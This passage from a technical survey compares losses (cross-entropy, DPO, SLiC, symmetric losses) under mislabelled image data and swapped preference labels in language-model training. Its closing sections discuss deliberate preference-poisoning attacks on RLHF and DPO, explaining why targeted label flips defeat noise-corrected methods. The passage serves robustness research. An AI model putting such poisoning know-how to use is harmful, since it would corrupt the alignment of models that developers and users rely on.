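Another option is to keep ordinary cross-entropy and clean the data. Li and colleagues used each example's gradient to find many of the wrong labels their pretrained models had memorised. They took the absolute values of the gradient in the last four blocks of the network and divided them by their sum. The resulting profile shows which parameters the example would change, regardless of the gradient's overall size. A memorised label produces a tiny gradient, but the profile of a memo labelled "letter" still combines the content of a memo with the error pattern of a letter.

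The method compares this profile with the average profile of each class. It then gives the example the label of the most similar other class, and flags the example if its new profile fits that class better than its old profile fitted the old label. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method found 31–72% of the wrong labels, and 94–98% of its flags were correct. Checking 5,000 images took less than half a minute.

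Li and colleagues compared this with two other ways of choosing what to remove. The first takes the examples with the highest loss in the final model. Confident learning, the second, trains four further models, each on three quarters of the data, and looks for labels that contradict their predictions on the remaining quarter. These are the vision transformer's test accuracies after retraining:

| Training labels (share wrong) | No removal | Gradient profile | Highest loss | Confident learning |
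|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human (40%) | 72.1% | 89.1% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric (about 60%) | 48.1% | 94.7% | 75.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100, human (40%) | 68.9% | 75.7% | 73.0% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric (60%) | 54.1% | 86.9% | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Food photographs from the web (18%) | 80.3% | 82.2% | 81.4% | 82.3% |

At about 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removal adds 47 points, while α-MAE adds 30 over cross-entropy in the earlier table. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues started from pretrained models and trained them well past their peak. They didn't retrain with a reshaped loss, so we don't know how much of the gain such a loss would have achieved on the same models, or whether combining it with removal would help further.

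Someone who controls the training run can use the loss after two epochs, which separated wrong from right labels on CIFAR-10 about as well as the gradient profile did. The gradient method is most useful when only the finished model is available. It is weaker on text, where it ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one in 72% of cases, averaged over nine settings, compared with 95% for images.

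Correcting wrong labels is harder than removing the mislabeled examples. The method also proposes a replacement for each wrong label. This replacement was the true class in 39–93% of cases, depending on the dataset, with a median of 73%, so replacing labels automatically would leave many wrong. Some inputs, including many documents in RVL-CDIP, fit no class. The retraining experiments only removed examples.

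Cleaning also makes the choice of loss less important. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, the vision transformer flagged about 30% of the training set, and removing those examples lowers the share of wrong labels from 40% to roughly 16%. Under symmetric noise at about 60%, the share falls below 10%. Most labels for a clear-cut image are then correct again, as the Crammer-Singer loss requires. No one seems to have tested whether a network trained with that loss on cleaned data matches one trained with cross-entropy.

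## Wrong preference labels in language-model training

After a language model has learned to write fluent text, developers often train it further on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Learning from these marks is classification with two classes, and a wrong mark is a flipped label. With two classes, all multi-class hinge losses based on score differences reduce to the same loss, and the correct label has a majority whenever fewer than half of the marks on a given kind of pair are wrong. The case against the Crammer-Singer loss therefore doesn't apply to preference labels. The effect of wrong marks depends on the shape of the loss, how long training runs and how many marks are wrong.

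### A comparison as a labelled example

Suppose that r(a) and r(b) are numbers for the quality of answers a and b. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the label +1 if a is marked as better and −1 if b is. The score is r(a) − r(b). Swapping the answers reverses the signs of both the label and the score, so we can always list the answer marked as better first. The margin m is then the r value of that answer minus the r value of the other.

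The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that a beats b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). Fitting it to the marks by maximum likelihood means minimising the logistic loss of m. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate network, the reward model, learns r this way. The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards without drifting far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It defines the margin through the language model's own probabilities:

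m = β·[log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))]

Here π(·) is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀(·) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the scale.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss instead. On the same margin, the two losses are

DPO = log(1 + exp(−m))

SLiC = max(0, 1 − m)

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes the same comparison, describing DPO as logistic regression and SLiC as almost a support vector machine. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version for human feedback that differs in comparing the answers' log-probabilities without subtracting those of the starting model, and in adding a cross-entropy term on a reference answer to keep the model close to its start. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang,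 Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, SLiC and IPO, which uses a squared loss, as members of one family of convex losses.

### The push from one swapped pair

A swapped pair pushes the worse answer's probability up and the better one's down. The table shows the size of that push, in units of β, for different leads of the truly better answer:

| Lead of the better answer | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
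|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0 |

DPO starts with every lead at zero because the model hasn't yet changed from the starting model. Correct and swapped pairs then push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so it moves in the direction of the majority. In the last two rows, the model has already adopted the wrong order. Once the wrong answer leads by more than 1, swapped pairs keep increasing that lead only under the logistic loss.

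In Zhao and colleagues' version of the hinge loss, the starting model's log-probabilities determine how far one answer initially leads the other. If the better answer already leads by the margin, a correct label contributes no gradient except through the added cross-entropy term, as the gradient in *3D-Properties* (2024) shows. A swapped label on the same pair contributes the full hinge gradient.

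### Why the size of the margin matters

In ordinary classification only the sign of the score matters. In DPO the size matters too, because it determines how far the language model's behaviour changes. For pairs with a clear better answer, a share ρ of random swaps and unlimited data, the best margin for the better answer is log[(1 − ρ)/ρ] under the logistic loss and 1 under the hinge loss:

| Share of swapped pairs | Best margin, logistic | Best margin, hinge |
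|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 1 |

The two margins are equal when about 27% of the labels are swapped. With more swaps, the hinge loss moves the model further towards the better answers. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 58, compared with about 22,000 for a margin of 1. Real training usually stops well short of these limits, but the calculation suggests that heavy noise weakens DPO's effect more than SLiC's.

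### How often preference labels are wrong

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published error rates and put the typical range at 20–40%:

| Who or what marked the pairs | Kind of data | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Chat questions (MT-Bench) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | Chat questions (MT-Bench) | 15–34% |
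| AI judges | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues | about 28–30% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Answers to web questions (WebGPT) | 35% |

All of these figures come from 2024 or earlier, so the rows for AI judges and reward models describe outdated systems.

A human mark is also not necessarily wrong when a model disagrees with it. The better of Zhao and colleagues' two ranking models agreed with 73% of human marks on held-out summaries. If the model and the people erred independently and equally often, an error rate of 16% each would produce the 27% disagreement. On many pairs, the two answers are about equally good, so neither choice is clearly wrong.

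### Swapping a known share of pairs

Gao and colleagues measured how much wrong preference labels harm training. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise posts and respond in dialogues, and used a larger reward model as the source of correct preferences. They then ran DPO with 5% to 50% of the labels wrong and counted how often the reward model preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's.

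Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This matches the earlier argument about sample size, in which the effect of noise grows steeply as the rate nears one half. Training still improved the model at 45% noise. Random swaps did about as much harm as errors concentrated on pairs of similar quality. A higher β, which is meant to keep the model closer to its starting point, didn't help, and more dropout made the results worse.

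Moderate label noise did little harm in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). On a planning task, DPO's win rate against another model fell from 83.0% with 10% of the labels swapped to 79.6% with 30% swapped.

### Logistic against hinge on a language model

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) ran the most direct comparison of the two losses on a language model. They had GPT-2 large continue the openings of film reviews, aiming for positive reviews, and used a sentiment classifier to supply the true rewards. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, swapped the labels in 40% of the 10,000 training pairs, and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, fewer than two passes over the data.

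They also introduced rDPO, which applies the backward correction described earlier to the DPO loss, and tested cDPO, an older method that mixes the losses for the two possible labels with weights 1 − ρ and ρ. The middle column below is calculated for clear-cut pairs and unlimited data, with the same β for all methods:

| Method | Best margin at 40% swaps | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
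| rDPO | no limit | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.83 |

With clean labels, DPO reached 0.99. The rewards fall in almost the same order as the best margins, which supports the idea that noise harms training here by keeping the model close to its starting point. cDPO does worst in theory because the data already contain swapped labels and its loss then softens the labels by the same amount.

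SLiC had a higher reward than DPO at all five points where Chowdhury and colleagues measured it, but usually by only 0.01 or 0.02. The gap was 0.16 at 400 steps, because DPO had temporarily dropped to 0.72. Rewards for individual reviews had a standard deviation of about 0.3. One task at one noise rate isn't enough to establish that the hinge loss is more robust, but the results show no sign of the advantage that cross-entropy has over Crammer-Singer with many classes. No one seems to have compared DPO and SLiC on a current language model across several swap rates, or varied the length of training on the same noisy pairs.

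### What noise-corrected DPO does

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction adds the constant ρ/(1 − 2ρ) to the weight DPO gives each pair in the gradient. At ρ = 0.4 that constant is 2, so a pair whose two responses the model scores equally gets a weight of 2.5 instead of 0.5. Swapped pairs also get more weight, but correct pairs outnumber them. Because the weights at this ρ only vary between 2 and 3, the corrected loss is almost a straight line and behaves much like the unhinged loss.

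Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified language model, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean data, the same factor as for a learner that counts mistakes. The push on each pair's margin also never falls below 2 at this noise rate, even after the model has fitted the pair, so long training could increase the margins without limit.

In the film-review test, rDPO was run with the exact noise rate, which is unknown for real data. On Anthropic's dialogues, Chowdhury and colleagues tried several rates and found that 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rDPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

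### Logistic, hinge and symmetric losses together

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, compared all three kinds of loss on pairs of handwritten digits. The larger digit was the better "answer", and a small convolutional network learned a reward for each image from 10,000 pairs over 100 epochs. Their sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is MAE for two classes, and their ramp loss is half the capped hinge loss. The table shows how often the network gave the larger digit the higher reward. The last column is calculated:

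| Share swapped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid | Full memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 58% |

Results for the logistic and hinge losses never differ by more than 0.7 points. Nishimori and colleagues drew the original labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so about 9% of them favoured the smaller digit before any swaps. Adding these to the swaps gives the last column, and the results for both losses are within about two points of it. After 100 epochs, both networks had probably memorised their labels, and a comparison after a few epochs might have given a different result.

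The ramp and sigmoid losses did much better because their gradients are small or zero on a pair whose label strongly contradicts the prediction. MAE learns slowly at first when there are many classes, but this is hardly a drawback with two, because the starting probability is one half and the initial gradient is 0.25, half that of the logistic loss. The ramp results also show that capping the hinge loss can make it far more robust.

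Nishimori and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Another language model judged whether its answers were more helpful than reference answers. These are the win rates:

| Method | Anthropic, no swaps | Anthropic, 40% | UltraFeedback, no swaps | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
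| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 5.2 points when 40% of the preference labels are swapped and by 3.0 points when none are, so only 2.2 points of the lead reflect greater tolerance of noise. Each average covers ten seeds used to generate answers, so the spread doesn't include differences between training runs. The test did not include the ordinary hinge loss.

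Nishimori and colleagues' result for rDPO contradicts that of Chowdhury and colleagues, but Nishimori and colleagues may have implemented rDPO incorrectly. Their printed formula adds the loss under the opposite label instead of subtracting it, which makes it a rescaled cDPO. If their code contains the same error, they didn't test noise-corrected DPO.

### Swaps that follow a pattern

*ROPO* (2024) argues that for preference pairs, class-dependent noise is equivalent to symmetric noise, because exchanging the two answers exchanges the labels. Nishimori and colleagues offer a proof of this. Annotators sometimes favour one kind of answer, such as those from a particular model, and Nishimori and colleagues apply their result to that case, but the equivalence fails there.

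Suppose that model A wrote the better answer in half of the pairs and model B in the other half. Annotators always mark A's answer as better when it is, but they also mark it as better in 40% of the pairs where B's is better. One reward model always prefers A's answer, so it is wrong on 50% of the pairs. A second is always right when B's answer is better and wrong on 40% of the pairs where A's is better, so it is wrong on 20% overall. The first disagrees with 30% of the annotators' marks and the second with 40%. Counting disagreements with the marks, which is a symmetric loss, therefore ranks the worse reward model higher, whatever order the answers are shown in. Randomizing the order does make the label errors symmetric if annotators instead favour whichever answer comes first.

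Recent experiments confirm that patterned errors need to be tested separately from random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) swapped pairs by length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers. Once these swaps reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, did worse than plain DPO. In *CompassDPO* (2026), which swapped up to 30% of safety comparisons at random, Dr.DPO was the strongest of the older methods. cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline there but still did noticeably worse at the higher rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a swap depend on the example. cDPO and rDPO were again only moderately resilient, though better than DPO. The paper's own method learns how likely each pair is to be swapped. Each of the three papers introduces a method that did best in its own comparison.

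### Deliberately swapped preferences

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, for DPO with a simplified, log-linear language model, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a pair shifts the training gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. This is because flipping a label changes the slope of the logistic loss by the same amount at every score. The hinge loss used in SLiC lacks this property, so the effect of a swap depends on what the model has already learned.

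Corrections for random noise offer little protection against an attacker who chooses which pairs to swap. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), noise-corrected DPO performed well under random swaps but not under targeted ones. The correction relies on correct pairs outnumbering swapped ones among similar examples. If an attacker swaps most pairs on one topic, the extra push that rDPO gives every pair strengthens the wrong order there. Dr.DPO has a related weakness because it gives more weight to pairs that are easy to fit, which may include the swapped pairs.

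Two methods designed for shifts in the data, WDPO and KLDPO, were relatively stable under the targeted attack, but they differed from the clean DPO solution when there was no attack. The ranking of the defences may change with the number of swaps and the features the model uses. No published experiment seems to compare DPO with SLiC on the same deliberately poisoned preferences.
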